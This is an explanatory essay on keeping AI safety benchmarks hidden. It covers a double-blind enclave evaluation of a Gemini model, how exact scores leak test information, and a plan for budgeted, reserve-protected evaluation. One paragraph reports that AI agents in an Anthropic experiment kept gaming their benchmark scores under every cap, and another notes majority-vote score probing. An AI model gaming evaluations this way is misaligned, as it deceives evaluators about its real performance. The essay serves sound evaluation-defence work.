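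AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with AILuminate prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime, and AVERI's staff graded the replies. The Singapore institute ran a second evaluation of the same model with its own prompts, about harmful content in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, had used only public material.

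The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. An enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud company also owned the model. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services signed and verified the report on what software was running, and that some of Google's code stayed proprietary, so AVERI could not have all of it inspected. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

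Encryption also doesn't stop scores from revealing information about the test. A developer that received an exact score after every run could still use the majority vote, which works without seeing the prompts. The evaluator therefore still needs a query budget, but the procedure makes one easy to enforce, because the evaluator can refuse to approve another run or arrange to be the only one who receives the results.

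The main benefit for the owner of a hidden test is being able to run reserve items on a proprietary model and still keep them in reserve. Trask and colleagues report that the main obstacles are now legal agreements and code review, not computing costs. Larger models will also need enclaves that span many machines.

### A plan for a benchmark of 5,000 items

Suppose an independent institute has a safety benchmark of 5,000 hidden prompts, each of which a model should either refuse or answer. Five developers want to use it while they improve their models, some of them with AI agents. The institute writes another 2,000 prompts of the same kind for a reserve, mixes all 7,000, and draws the two sets at random. It runs the models itself or in an enclave, under these rules:

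| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may query? | Five developers, each with one budget that covers its subsidiaries, contractors and agents |
| How often? | One model a week, and at most 50 a year |
| What comes back? | Every Monday, whether the model beat that developer's own best by at least half a point |
| When does feedback stop? | At the seventh improvement, counting the first submission |
| What does the institute publish? | One reserve score per developer at the end of the year, with the number of queries used |
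| When does it check for overfitting? | Every quarter, without telling developers the scores |
| What retires the working set? | A model scoring over 3 points higher on it than on the reserve |

The institute's staff debug the grader on a separate set of prompts. If they have to use the working set, they log the run, and any result that reaches a developer counts against that developer's budget.

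The plan relies more on restricting feedback than on the cap of 50, because agents in Anthropic's experiment kept gaming their scores under every practical cap. A developer's best score on the working set is within 4.7 points of its true score with 95 percent confidence, by the one-bit bound from earlier. The margin has to be 4.9 points to cover all five developers at once. Allowing 12 improvements instead of seven would raise it to 5.6 points, which is reasonable if developers are making real progress and running out of improvements. If the five secretly shared all their results, the margin would be 9.4 points.

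The published scores come from the reserve, which avoids that risk. Since developers get no feedback from it during the year, its 2,000 prompts give a margin of error of 4.1 points for all 20 quarterly scores at once, even if the developers collude. Publishing the scores uses up the reserve, so the institute needs 2,000 new prompts each year. It should write them at the start, along with the others, or the two sets may differ in ways that look like overfitting.

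The 3-point threshold accounts for the 20 comparisons in a year. For models with at least 80 percent accuracy, the chance of any false alarm during the year is below 5 percent. If a model's score on the working set is truly 4 points too high, a single check has a better than 80 percent chance of detecting it.

When a gap exceeds the threshold, the institute stops all feedback from the working set, publishes that quarter's reserve scores and prepares new sets. The log shows which submissions produced the gain, and if an agent found the method, the institute can ask for it to be reproduced. If no gap exceeds the threshold, the institute can use the working set for a second year with the same allowance. The set's margin would then rise to about 6.7 points, provided the developers learn nothing from one another's results. The institute should retire the set at the end of that year.

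The institute also retires any set whose prompts have leaked, regardless of its scores. If the experts who reread replies each quarter find a grader error, that alone doesn't retire the set; the institute fixes the grader, rescores the stored replies and publishes a list of the results that changed.
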